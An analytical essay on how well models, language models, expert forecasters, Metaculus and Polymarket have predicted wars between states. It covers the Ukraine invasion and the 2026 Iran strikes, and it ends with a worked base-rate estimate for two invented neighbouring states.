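The weighted average of these positions is 7.4 years, which is already a forecast. The model goes further and asks which governments would challenge each other. If France challenges Germany, each of the others backs the side closer to its own position, and the three at seven years are equally far from both. France's chance of prevailing is therefore 33.6/(33.6 + 24.8), or 0.575. For this pair, the model values winning at 2, losing at −2 and no change at 0. It treats Germany's salience of 0.8 as the chance that Germany resists. If Germany does not resist, France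 wins outright. Before any adjustment for appetite for risk, a challenge is worth

0.8 × [0.575 × 2 + 0.425 × (−2)] + 0.2 × 2 = 0.64

to France. Leaving Germany alone is worth 0 if Germany is certain to keep its position, so France challenges. The same calculation gives Germany 0.62 from challenging France, which cares less about the issue and may not resist. When both sides expect to gain, the model predicts conflict. When only one does, the other gives way in whole or in part, and when neither does, nothing changes. The governments then move to new positions and the process repeats.

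Bueno de Mesquita forecast a delay of 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the talks were prolonged, and the actual delay was 8.83. Scholz and colleagues' version of the model gave 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 after each of the next four, and then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. Because it never settles on a value, its forecast depends on when the analyst stops it. They could not reproduce a second published example.

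The result also depends on the chance that a rival left alone will keep its position, which nobody measured. Scholz and colleagues set it at 1 to match the published graphs, but some of Bueno de Mesquita's papers use 0.5. At 0.5, Germany might move towards the middle without any pressure. Under Scholz and colleagues' formulas, leaving it alone is then worth 0.75 to France, more than the 0.64 from a challenge, so France no longer makes one. In a forecast of war, this arbitrary setting could decide whether the model predicts a confrontation.

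### What "90 per cent accurate" means

The best-known claim for the model is that it was right in about 90 per cent of more than 1,700 cases. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) attributes the figure to evaluations by Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who worked with the model. Feder said in *The New Nostradamus*, a profile of Bueno de Mesquita, that the CIA's tests used forecasts made before the events.

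Even Bueno de Mesquita finds it unclear what the model's accuracy figure of about 90 per cent means, since most of the assessments do not explain how they measured accuracy. The experts who supplied the inputs were also right about 90 per cent of the time. But the model predicted the exact outcome in about 60 per cent of cases, twice the experts' rate, and Feder found that it was right when the two disagreed. This is decent evidence that the calculation adds something to the experts' numbers. The advantage lay mostly in placing an outcome more exactly on a scale, however, so it may matter less for forecasting whether war will break out, where there are only two possible outcomes.

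Most of the cases were also not about war. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, lists eighteen typical questions, including what policy Egypt would adopt towards Israel, who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. None is about whether a war between two states will begin. A host introducing him in Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game* credited him with predicting the Persian Gulf War well in advance. That success is hard to evaluate without knowing how many other crises he assessed and how often he forecast a war that did not happen.

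The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for studying how badly experts forecast, similarly objected that a 90 per cent hit rate is no achievement for someone predicting that it won't rain in Phoenix. He added that beating individual experts is easy, because averaging their forecasts usually does so. Bueno de Mesquita replied by testing a newer version of his model against a forecast of no change. Using only data from 1980, the model forecast how democratic each of about 100 countries would be in every year to 2008. It did worse than the no-change forecast until about 1990 and better afterwards. However, he ran this test long after the Cold War had ended in a wave of new democracies, and any model that predicted a general drift towards democracy would have beaten the no-change forecast over those years.

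Tests on European Union decisions are more informative because they compare the models with an average of the same inputs. The errors below are in points on a 0-to-100 scale, with every government given equal influence.

| Forecast | Mean error, 162 issues | Median error, 162 issues | Mean error, 9 issues with data on resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 20.5 | 21.5 |
| New model | 22.8 | 12.7 | 8.9 |
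| Weighted average of starting positions | 22.5 | 14.4 | 11.8 |

The original model, which was the source of the 90 per cent figure, did worse than the weighted average. Bueno de Mesquita points out that EU governments cooperate and trade votes, whereas he designed his models for bargaining under threat. This is a fair defence. On the 37 issues with no existing policy to fall back on, where he expected harder bargaining, the new model's mean error was 16.9, compared with 19.4 for the weighted average.

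In the new model, actors can threaten and coerce each other without knowing how the other will respond. The model also requires a fourth input, resolve, which measures how strongly an actor prefers holding its position to reaching a deal. Experts had estimated resolve for only nine issues. The new model was clearly the best on those nine, but its mean error rose from 8.9 to 22.2 when Bueno de Mesquita replaced the experts' estimates with the same middling value for every actor.

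This supports the objection that much of the forecast comes from the experts who supply the inputs. The model is most useful to someone who already knows which actors will hold firm. Before a war, outsiders often know least about this, because governments have reasons to bluff.

### The theory of war on historical data

Bueno de Mesquita also developed a theory of when states fight, most fully in *War and Reason*, a 1992 book with David Lalman. In its central game, two states choose whether to make demands, negotiate, give in or use force, according to what each expects to gain. The original test covered only 707 dyad-years, all from Europe between 1816 and 1970.

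Bennett and Stam (2000), in *A Cross-Validation of Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's International Interaction Game*, extended the test to the whole world from 1816 to 1984. They found support for the theory among politically relevant pairs of states, but a less clear relationship among all pairs. *A universal test of an expected utility theory of war* (2000) added control variables and again found that the theory's main variables raised the odds of conflict less when the data included every pair. Most of the cases were new to the theory, which makes this a harder test than the original, but it still measured how well the theory's predictions correlated with past behaviour and did not produce forecasts for later years.

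Bennett and Stam later compared the theory's performance by region in a book discussed on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. The theory predicted conflict reasonably well in Europe and somewhat less well in the Middle East and Asia. In the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa, conflict was less common when the theory predicted war than when it did not.

Bennett and Stam concluded that the theory assumes Western preferences. The blogger prefers another explanation, that leaders in those two regions faced civil war far more often than war with another state, while the theory treats each state as a single actor with no enemies at home. This seems more plausible, if only because much of the Americas is Western too. Either way, the theory's record in Europe does not show how well it would do elsewhere.

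### ICEWS and its five events

DARPA, the American military's research agency, launched the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), the source of Herlé's event data, in 2008. Its purpose was to forecast five kinds of event in individual countries:

- rebellion
- insurgency
- violence between ethnic or religious groups
- domestic political crisis
- international crisis

The programme began with a contest in which teams had to predict such events from historical data. Lockheed Martin's team won by combining six models, including simulations of how groups within a country interact, logistic regressions, a Bayesian model and models of links between countries. Researchers from the winning team later published monthly forecasts for the following six months, and reported few misses and false alarms.

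Only one of the five events, international crisis, concerns relations between states. It includes heightened tension that could lead to conflict, so a forecast of a crisis can be correct without any fighting. Rebellions and insurgencies often last for years, and their continuation is easy to predict once they have begun, so a high score across all five events need not reflect skill in forecasting international crises.

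ICEWS could not have been tested on many interstate wars either, because COW lists only two new ones from 2000 to 2007, the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. It is therefore better evidence about combining models than about forecasting wars between states.

### VIEWS and its competitions

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts how many people will die in armed conflict. Its team has also held open competitions to forecast future violence. In the first, entrants submitted forecasts by September 2020 for each month from October 2020 to March 2021, covering whole countries and small areas of Africa. They predicted the change in deaths rather than the number, because it is too easy to predict that violent places will stay violent.

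*The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022), written by the organisers, reports that models could predict changes in deaths better than a baseline, and that those using the recent history and location of conflict did particularly well, even with few other predictors. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that entered the later competition, is less positive. It cites the first competition as evidence that it is often hard to beat simple rules on common measures with forecasts of a single number. Both could be right, because the organisers also used new measures, including one for whether a forecast got the direction of change right.

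Vesco and colleagues emphasise that a combination of all the entries was significantly better than the average entry. This is less impressive than it sounds. If M forecasts f₁, …, f_M have the mean f̄ and the outcome is y, then

(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ(fᵢ − y)² − (1/M) Σ(fᵢ − f̄)²

The last term cannot be negative, so the squared error of a plain average of the forecasts can never exceed the mean squared error of the individual forecasts. Suppose one team forecasts no change, another forecasts 100 more deaths and the true increase is 80. Their squared errors are 6,400 and 400, with a mean of 3,400. The combined forecast of 50 has a squared error of 900, which is far below the mean but above the second team's 400, so beating the best single entry would be a more demanding test.

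Teams in the later competition had to forecast a full probability distribution of deaths, such as a 95 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of more than 100. The forecasts covered July 2024 to June 2025. Mittermaier and colleagues entered a model for 13,110 small areas in Africa and the Middle East. It first estimates the chance of any deaths in an area, then the likely number if there are some. In tests on 2018 to 2023, their models almost always beat benchmarks built from conflict history, but by tiny margins.

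Small differences are to be expected when fewer than 0.4 per cent of the monthly observations contain any deaths. A common score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast chance of at most x deaths, y is the actual number, and the second term is 1 once x reaches y and 0 below that. Lower scores are better. Suppose that 0.4 per cent of areas have 100 deaths each and the rest have none. Forecasting no deaths anywhere scores 0.40 on average. A very good model that limits the risk to 2 per cent of areas, and correctly gives each of them a 20 per cent chance of 100 deaths, scores 0.32. That is only 0.08 deaths per area better, even though the model identifies every dangerous area. Mittermaier and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with simulated data.

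They also ranked the models country by country. Theirs clearly beat the benchmarks in years when violence occurred, but the benchmarks ranked higher in countries without violence. The results for all countries are the fairer guide, because nobody can select the violent years in advance and looking only at those years hides false alarms.

Neither competition shows how well the models forecast wars between states. VIEWS counts deaths in any conflict that involves a government and assigns them to the place where they occurred, so deaths from a civil war and a foreign invasion go into the same total. The war between Israel and Iran fell in the last month of the later competition, but correctly forecasting it would barely have improved a model's overall score.

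No standing system appears to score its forecasts of new wars between states separately. Doing so would not be difficult, since Uppsala's data list both sides of each conflict, but these wars start so rarely that the score would take many years to become informative.

### Language models as forecasters

Large language models can work from the text of news reports, which has to be reduced to numbers for a statistical model. The 2026 tests on conflict zones gave poor results, but they used models from 2024 and mostly concerned violence within countries.

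Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 on 22 countries. The models had to predict whether deaths in a 30-day period would exceed the recent level by more than 30 per cent. This happened in 132 of the 660 test cases, which ran from about September 2023 to February 2026. For comparison, a logistic regression used eleven facts about the preceding weeks, such as the number of deaths and whether it was rising. The published figures for precision and recall imply these results:

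| Forecast | Recall | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 83% | 66% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 39% | 1.3 |
| Logistic regression | 59% | 34% | 1.8 |

Seven countries, including Myanmar and South Sudan, had the least English-language coverage per violent event, and Llama predicted escalation in all 210 of their cases. GPT-4o predicted escalation in none of the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, although these cases cover June 2025, when Israel and Iran fought. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into types instead of forecasting.

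The comparison was unequal, though. The language models received only the country's name and the dates, and most of the test months came after their training data ended. No human analyst could time an escalation from a country's name either. Nemkova writes that the models had all the information the regression had, but the description of the test contradicts this. A more serious failure is that the models' overall scores fell when they were also given counts of violent events for the previous three months. Even then, they had no recent figures for deaths, which were what they had to forecast.

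*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) reports a fairer test, with 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. Llama received 60 days of conflict statistics, economic indicators and the forecasts of two machine-learning models, and had to predict escalation over the next two weeks. The best method had Llama identify why it was uncertain and then take a matching step, such as giving recent evidence more weight. This caught 68 per cent of escalations, compared with 38 per cent for a single direct answer. But escalation followed only about 26 per cent of its warnings, compared with 21 per cent of all cases, so its likelihood ratio was about 1.35.

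The probabilities were no more useful. After recalibration, every version had a Brier score of about 0.166, the same as forecasting the base rate of 21 per cent for every case (0.21 × 0.79 = 0.166).

Language models have done much better on general forecasting questions when they can search for information. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of a model search the news and forecast independently, and a supervising model then looks up facts they disagree on. On ForecastBench, a widely used set of forecasting questions, the system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, the system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using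 the price alone. Language models have improved considerably since then, so these results probably understate what current systems can do.

Whether this skill carries over to wars is less certain. ForecastBench includes questions unrelated to war, such as the ratings of chess players. Alur and colleagues also found that language models give probabilities too close to 50 per cent, and the researchers correct this by pushing each probability towards 0 or 100 per cent. If the correction doubles the log-odds, for example, 60 per cent becomes 69 per cent and 5 per cent becomes 0.3 per cent. When the event does not happen, forecasts of 5 per cent and 0.3 per cent both get almost perfect Brier scores, although the first implies about eighteen times the risk of the second. A system could therefore match superforecasters on hundreds of general questions and still give a probability of war that is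 far too high or too low.

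## Human forecasters and prediction markets on recent wars

Superforecasters earned their reputation in a tournament that covered all of world politics, so their record there does not show how well they forecast wars. The best evidence on that comes from an old set of questions about borders, public forecasts that thousands of people made about two recent wars, and betting markets on military strikes.

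### Tetlock's experts and the tournaments

Philip Tetlock began testing expert forecasts in the 1980s. In the project he published as *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists gave probabilities for events one, three and five years ahead, inside and outside their own fields. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recall in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that specialists struggled to beat either people from other fields or forecasts extrapolated from past rates of change in leaders, policies and economic indicators. Reviewers often exaggerated this into a finding that experts did no better than chimps throwing darts, which the project did not show.

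IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, later ran a forecasting tournament. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers who made nearly a million forecasts. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that they were overconfident by only 3 per cent over three years, and by 1 per cent if they had training and worked in teams. That error is small for most questions, but it could still make an estimate of a low risk of war several times too low. National security officials do much worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) calls their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident" and notes that they rarely state explicit probabilities, though doing so would let them learn from their mistakes.

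The tournament also compared two ways of combining forecasts. The organisers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to a prediction market, where they traded on 261 events, or to a prediction poll, where they stated probabilities. Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi report in *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?* that the market was more accurate than a plain average of the poll's forecasts. The poll was more accurate only after the organisers had processed its forecasts further. But traders in the market earned no money, and the poll's teams held meetings that may have made their members more motivated.

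### Forecasts of border changes over 25 years

In 1997 Tetlock asked 34 forecasters how likely each of 40 changes to national borders, through secession, negotiation or force, was within 5, 10 and 25 years. Nine of the forecasters had written on secession, civil war or boundary disputes. By 2022 nine of the changes had happened, including changes to the borders between Russia and Ukraine, Russia and Georgia, and Armenia and Azerbaijan. The forecasters also judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, a question Tetlock had first asked a smaller group in 1988.

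Tetlock and colleagues' published counts and scores give these results, with recall and precision at a threshold of 50 per cent:

| | Borders, experts | Borders, others | Nuclear status, experts | Nuclear status, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Skill against the base rate | 24% | 28% | 56% | 25% |
| Recall | 37% | 34% | 74% | 41% |
| Precision | 76% | 73% | 77% | 55% |

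Specialists were clearly better than non-specialists at forecasting nuclear proliferation, but not border changes. Both groups still beat a base rate calculated with hindsight, which nobody could have known in 1997. Their forecasts of border change were too low on average. As the time horizon lengthened, their errors on borders grew 2.5 times as fast as their errors on nuclear status.

These results are only loosely related to war, since South Sudan left Sudan after a referendum and many wars leave borders unchanged. The recall of 37 per cent is also based on the same nine changes, which each forecaster judged at three horizons. Forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round down to zero when the chance was closer to zero than to 10 per cent. As a result, 65 per cent of all answers were zero. Most useful forecasts of war between two particular states fall between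 zero and 10 per cent, and the scale has no values in that range.

The 1997 group also forecast whether a nuclear weapon would be used in combat. Proliferation experts put the chance within 25 years at 11 per cent on average, and the others at 18 per cent. No state used one, so the experts had the better (lower) Brier score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. For such events Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, −ln(*f*), where *f* is the probability given to what actually happened. If a war breaks out, forecasts of 10 per cent and 1 per cent get similar Brier scores, 0.81 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 4.6.

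### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

The forecasting site Metaculus, whose users state probabilities without betting money, opened a question in December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* gives the dated forecasts, which are set here beside what was publicly known:

| Date | Metaculus | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | American intelligence had reported a Russian plan to invade with 175,000 troops |
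| 18 January | 52% | Talks between Russia and the West had ended without agreement |
| 12 February | 65% | The White House had said the day before that an invasion could begin at any time |
| 19 February | 75% | President Biden had said the day before that he was convinced Putin had decided to invade |
| Last days before the invasion | 89% | |

Other forecasters were in the same range that winter. The Economist reported 43 per cent from prediction markets on 1 January, according to Strijbis and colleagues. In a poll of 362 scholars of international relations that opened on 16 December, 56 per cent expected Russia to use force against Ukraine within a year, 20 per cent did not, and the rest did not know. That 56 per cent is a share of respondents, not a probability. If every scholar had put the chance at 55 per cent, nearly all would have answered yes.

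*Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) reports that about 19 per cent of international crises since 1945 that began with a non-violent military move, such as a mobilisation, led to serious clashes or full-scale war. Ten weeks before the invasion, the Metaculus forecast was well above this rate, and Metaculus says it was also higher than the forecasts of many commentators.

The forecast was less impressive over the whole period. Metaculus' *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021) records a baseline score of −6.1 for its 1,157 forecasters. On this scale, a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. The forecasters therefore did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50 per cent, and about as well as one of 48 per cent.

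It is also unclear how much the crowd added to what Washington was saying. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) described the 175,000-troop plan when the question opened on 10 December, and the intelligence report said the attack could come early in the new year. By 19 February, a forecaster who believed the American government would have put the chance of an invasion that year close to 100 per cent, while the Metaculus crowd still put it at 75 per cent. Some doubt was reasonable, since American intelligence had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and one war is not enough to judge whether 75 per cent was too cautious.

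The questions also differed. The scholars' question would have counted a limited attack in the Donbas. Nick-Nolan (2021), a user of Good Judgment Open, asked whether NATO or one of its members would accuse Russia of invading by 31 May, while the RAND and Metaculus questions ran to the end of the year. *Ukraine Warcasting* looked at how the platforms had rated the threat and found them hard to compare directly.

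Warning models are even harder to place on the same timeline. VIEWS does not distinguish civil wars from invasions, and fighting in the Donbas had been killing people in Ukraine since 2014. A forecast that the deaths would continue would have looked good in January 2022 without indicating whether an invasion was coming.

After the war began, forecasters overestimated the Russian army. In mid-March they put the chance that at least three of six big cities would fall by 1 June at 70 per cent, and a week later they put it at 53 per cent, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022). By June Russia had captured only two large Ukrainian cities, Kherson and Mariupol.

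### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Polymarket, a betting site that records its trades on a public blockchain, had listed contracts on whether the United States would strike Iran by each of dozens of dates. Each contract paid a dollar if a strike happened by its date, so a price of 20 cents implied a chance of about 20 per cent. The early January prices below come from *Trump's Venezuela Strike Raises Odds Of A Broader War With Iran* (Verma, 2026), and the others come from *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026).

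| Date of price | Strike by 31 January | Strike by 28 February | Strike by 31 March | Latest deadline reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 18% | – | 28% | 35% (30 June) |
| 14 January | 78% | – | – | – |
| 30 January | – | about 60% | – | – |
| 21 February | – | 20% | 63% | 75% (31 December) |
| 27 February | – | 7% | – | – |

Traders were confident of a strike in January, when none came, and thought one very unlikely the day before it happened. Yet throughout the last week they expected a strike at some point in 2026. Dividing the price for 28 February (0.20) by the price for the end of the year (0.75) implies a 27 per cent chance that a strike, if it came at all, would come within the week.

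The approaching deadline alone can explain the fall from 60 to 7 per cent, without any drop in the daily risk of a strike. If traders on 30 January thought a strike equally likely on each of the next 29 days, a price of 60 per cent meant a risk of about 3 per cent a day. With two days left, the same daily risk gives a price of 6 per cent. The price of any single contract will therefore fall towards zero as its deadline approaches if the daily risk stays the same.

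These contracts would also have paid out in full after a single raid like the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, so they were not forecasts of war. A forecaster still had to estimate how likely a strike was to lead to war.

### How often market warnings come true

Fan and colleagues collected 208 events with Polymarket contracts from international conflicts, including strikes, ceasefires, sanctions and talks. They dated each event by its first report on the web. One day before that report, the most heavily traded contract stood at 50 per cent or more for 109 of the 193 events that had a contract open, a recall of 56 per cent. A week before, recall was 43 per cent. In the same test on 51 central bank decisions, whose dates were public in advance, recall was 100 per cent a day before and 98 per cent a week before.

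Military strikes were among the hardest events to foresee. Their median price a day ahead was 32 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for talks, meetings and calls. This gap is unsurprising, since governments announce meetings but try to hide attacks. It also means that Polymarket's record across all events makes it look better at forecasting war than it is.

Recall alone ignores false alarms. Fan and colleagues therefore also tested warnings that an event would happen within seven days, on 12,573 daily sets of prices, of which 494 (3.9 per cent) preceded an event within the week. They compared two ways of reading the prices. One took the contract with the nearest deadline at least a week away. The other used the contracts for all the deadlines together to work out the chance for exactly seven days. At a threshold of 50 per cent, their figures imply:

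| Forecast | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single contract | 43.5% | 24.1% | 5.6% | 8 | 0.062 |
| All deadlines together | 18.8% | 44.5% | 1.0% | 20 | 0.033 |
| 3.9% every day | – | – | – | 1 | 0.038 |

Treating the single contract as a seven-day forecast would have scored worse than forecasting 3.9 per cent every day. But that misreads the contract, which may have had weeks longer to run. Using all the deadlines gives a modest skill of about 13 per cent, though more than half of the warnings were still wrong.

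The 3.9 per cent is also much higher than the weekly risk for an ordinary pair of states, because people open a market only when they are already worried. A likelihood ratio of 20 among confrontations in the news is therefore more useful than the same ratio among all pairs of states. But the contracts come from only 45 storylines, such as the confrontation between the United States and Iran, so all these figures have wide margins of error.

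Many of the false alarms were for events that happened after the contract's deadline. In 21 of 57 cases where an event eventually happened, a contract with an earlier deadline had closed at 50 per cent or more on at least one day and then expired worthless. The contract for a strike on Iran in January, once priced at 78 per cent, was one of these. Someone who evacuated staff that month would have done so six weeks before the strike.

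Other confident forecasts were wrong. In *The Coming War with Japan* (1991), George Friedman and Meredith LeBard predicted that the United States and Japan would fight again within about twenty years. Nobody scores books like this, so successful predictions are easier to remember than failed ones. Online forecasters have at least left a complete record. In March 2022, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Russia invade any country other than Ukraine in 2022?* (2022) put the chance at 10 per cent, and the question resolved as no.

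### Bets placed just before the strikes

Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, found that between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC on 28 February, traders bet large sums on an imminent attack on Iran. The strikes began at 06:15. Six newly created accounts together made about $1.2 million from the contract for that date, according to *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

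New accounts that make large bets on an unlikely outcome hours before a secret operation are suspicious. Some of the other evidence of insider betting is weaker. GZERO Media reports that more than 150 accounts bet correctly on the exact date the day before, but on a site with millions of accounts and a contract for almost every date, some people will have backed any given day. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) cites a firm's finding that suspected insiders won 98 per cent of their bets, which would mean little if the firm chose the accounts because they won.

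The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) avoids this problem by counting losing bets too. It examined 66,425 bets of at least $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less. Overall, 14 per cent won, compared with 52 per cent of those on military and defence questions. Because no bet cost more than 35 cents on the dollar, accurate prices would have produced a win rate of at most 35 per cent. The Collective accepts that this does not prove insider trading, since prices can be too low for other reasons. One attack can also settle dozens of contracts, so a few surprises could account for many of the wins.

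*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market, brought in April 2026. Prosecutors charged an army master sergeant with using classified information about the January operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000.

If insiders do trade, their bets might serve as a warning to others. Fan and colleagues tested this by taking a forecast based on prices and adding the previous day's net purchases by new accounts, large accounts and accounts with a record of good timing. The ROC area for events within three days fell from 0.935 to 0.923, so the extra information did not help. However, they took readings only once a day, at midnight UTC. On 28 February that was five hours before the surge, so the test could not have detected it.

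Across all of Fan and colleagues' events, the share of contracts priced at 50 per cent or more rose from 56 per cent a day ahead to 64 per cent six hours ahead and 78 per cent in the last minute. Part of this late rise may come from insiders, and part from news reports that their searches missed. An hour's notice might help someone reach a shelter, but it is far too short for diplomacy. The price signal would also become less reliable if people acted on it, because anyone willing to lose some money could fake a surge in prices.

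### Calibration on a million questions

Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published a much broader test in *PNAS* in October 2026. They examined about one million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* that events forecast at *p* per cent happened about *p* per cent of the time. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, had suggested that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract is more cautious and mentions systematic over- and underestimation in "highly consequential areas", but does not name those areas.

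Good calibration across all questions is almost no evidence of good calibration on war. Conflict questions made up only 3,686 of the 2.37 million Polymarket markets in Fan and colleagues' data, or 0.16 per cent. At that rate, a million questions would include about 1,600 on conflict. Suppose all 1,600 were forecast at 20 per cent but only 10 per cent came true. If another 98,400 questions were also forecast at 20 per cent and were perfectly calibrated, 19.8 per cent of the combined 100,000 would come true, which is too close to 20 per cent for anyone to notice the error.

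In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration errors on Kalshi depended on the subject, the time left until the contract resolved and the size of the trades. But Kalshi bans markets on war, as Quartz notes, so its errors cannot be used to correct a war forecast.

Strijbis and colleagues ran a small real-money market only for geopolitical events. In three rounds in 2023 and 2024, about 300 people at a time received €10 each and traded on 55 events, including a Chinese attack on Taiwan and the fall of several leaders. The Brier score was between 0.04 and 0.06 for most of each round. They call the market well calibrated but also found that it overestimated the chance of events by around 10 per cent, apparently meaning percentage points. With an error of that size, the market would put a 3 per cent risk of war at 13 per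 cent.

The way the market set its prices may explain part of this. An automated market maker sold shares at prices that rose with demand. A trader who pushed the probability of an event down from *p* to *p*′ paid *b* ln(*p*/*p*′), and made a profit of *b* ln[(1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)] if the event did not happen. The constant *b* set how much money it took to move the price. If *b* was €10, correcting a price from 10 to 2 per cent cost €16, more than a trader's whole starting capital, to win 85 cents. Moving a price from 50 to 42 per cent cost €1.74 to win €1.48. Traders therefore had little reason to correct small probabilities that were too high. Polymarket does not use this formula, but a trader there who bets against a war priced at 3 cents still ties up 97 cents to win three. For the same reason, very low prices on unlikely wars are probably still too high.

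Strijbis and colleagues also compared their market with Metaculus and Good Judgment Open on similar questions, and the market had the better Brier score (0.046 against 0.073). But recalculating the scores from their list of forecasts shows that nearly nine-tenths of this advantage came from Argentina's presidential election. On the six questions about Taiwan, ceasefires in Ukraine and Russian use of nuclear weapons, the polls did slightly better (0.007 against 0.009). None of the six events happened, so the lowest forecasts scored best, and the scores cannot show whether the market or the polls would have been better at predicting a war.

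Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, argues against judging markets by calibration, because a sports market that gave every team a 50 per cent chance would be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Decker compared the markets' Brier scores with those of rival forecasts. The markets consistently beat every rival except sports bookmakers, and on geopolitics they also beat VIEWS. This is a better test than calibration, but for war it puts VIEWS at a disadvantage. VIEWS forecasts monthly deaths, so someone has to convert its numbers into the chance of an event such as a strike by Friday, and traders can react to the morning's news.

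Decker also tested whether more money makes a market more accurate. Popular markets differ from obscure ones in many ways, so Decker used lucky wins to isolate the effect of money. People who win a bet tend to put the money into other markets they already follow, which sends extra cash to some markets more or less at random. The extra cash changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run. Fan and colleagues also found no sign that heavily traded contracts gave earlier warning. The hundreds of millions of dollars bet on Iran were therefore no reason to trust those prices more. A forecaster choosing between two contracts on the same war should consider the wording and the deadline before the trading volume.

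## Estimating the chance of war between two particular states

Most pairs of states have no prediction market, and where a market exists, it may pay out after a single air strike, even if there is no war. A forecaster can still estimate a usable probability by starting from how often similar pairs have fought and then adjusting. This example uses two invented neighbours, Ardan and Belmar, on 1 January 2027. They have had three disputes in the past twenty years, two over fishing and one over a strip of border land. They are not in a dispute now, but newspapers have begun to report tension between them.

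### Step 1: Fix the event, the threshold and the end date

The question "Will Ardan and Belmar go to war?" is too vague to forecast, because a skirmish, an air raid and an invasion could each count as war. A forecaster who doesn't define war in advance can later call a clash with 200 deaths a hit or a near miss, depending on which makes the forecast look better.

A better question is whether fighting between the two states' armed forces will start by 31 December 2027 and kill at least 1,000 military personnel within twelve months. This adds a deadline to the Correlates of War (COW) threshold. If fighting started in December 2027, the answer might not be known until late 2028. The forecaster should also name the source whose death count will settle the question.

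### Step 2: Choose a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable, and its base rate is the starting estimate. *Decomposing the Relationship Between Contiguity and Militarized Conflict* (Reed and Chiba, 2010) gives rates for 464,953 dyad-years from 1885 to 2000. A dispute began in 6.3 per cent of dyad-years for neighbours, including states less than 400 miles apart by sea, and in 0.16 per cent of the rest. These rates make neighbours about 39 times as likely to clash, although Reed and Chiba write that they are 97 per cent more likely. Roughly one dispute in twenty becomes a war, so multiplying the dispute rate by 5 per cent gives a rough chance of war.

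Ardan and Belmar's own record of three disputes in twenty years suggests 15 per cent a year, but three events are little to go on. One remedy is to treat the average for neighbours as if it were another twenty years of evidence:

(3 + 20 × 0.063)/(20 + 20) = 10.7 per cent

The weight of twenty years is a judgement, but using ten or forty years instead would still put the chance of war between 0.5 and 0.6 per cent.

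| Reference class | Chance of a dispute within a year | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.43% | 0.02% within a year |
| Neighbours | 6.3% | 0.3% within a year |
| Rivals with Ardan and Belmar's record | 10.7% | 0.5% within a year |
| Pairs already in a dispute | – | 5% per dispute |
| States already in a serious crisis | – | 17% per crisis |

The highest figure is about 800 times the lowest, so the choice of reference class can matter more than anything the forecaster does later. A common mistake is to start with the base rate for all pairs of states. Rao calls that rate almost useless, because most pairs have no active quarrel and any warning looks absurd beside it. A class can also be too narrow. Neighbours with a fishing dispute and an election due this year may never have fought a war simply because there have been so few such pairs.

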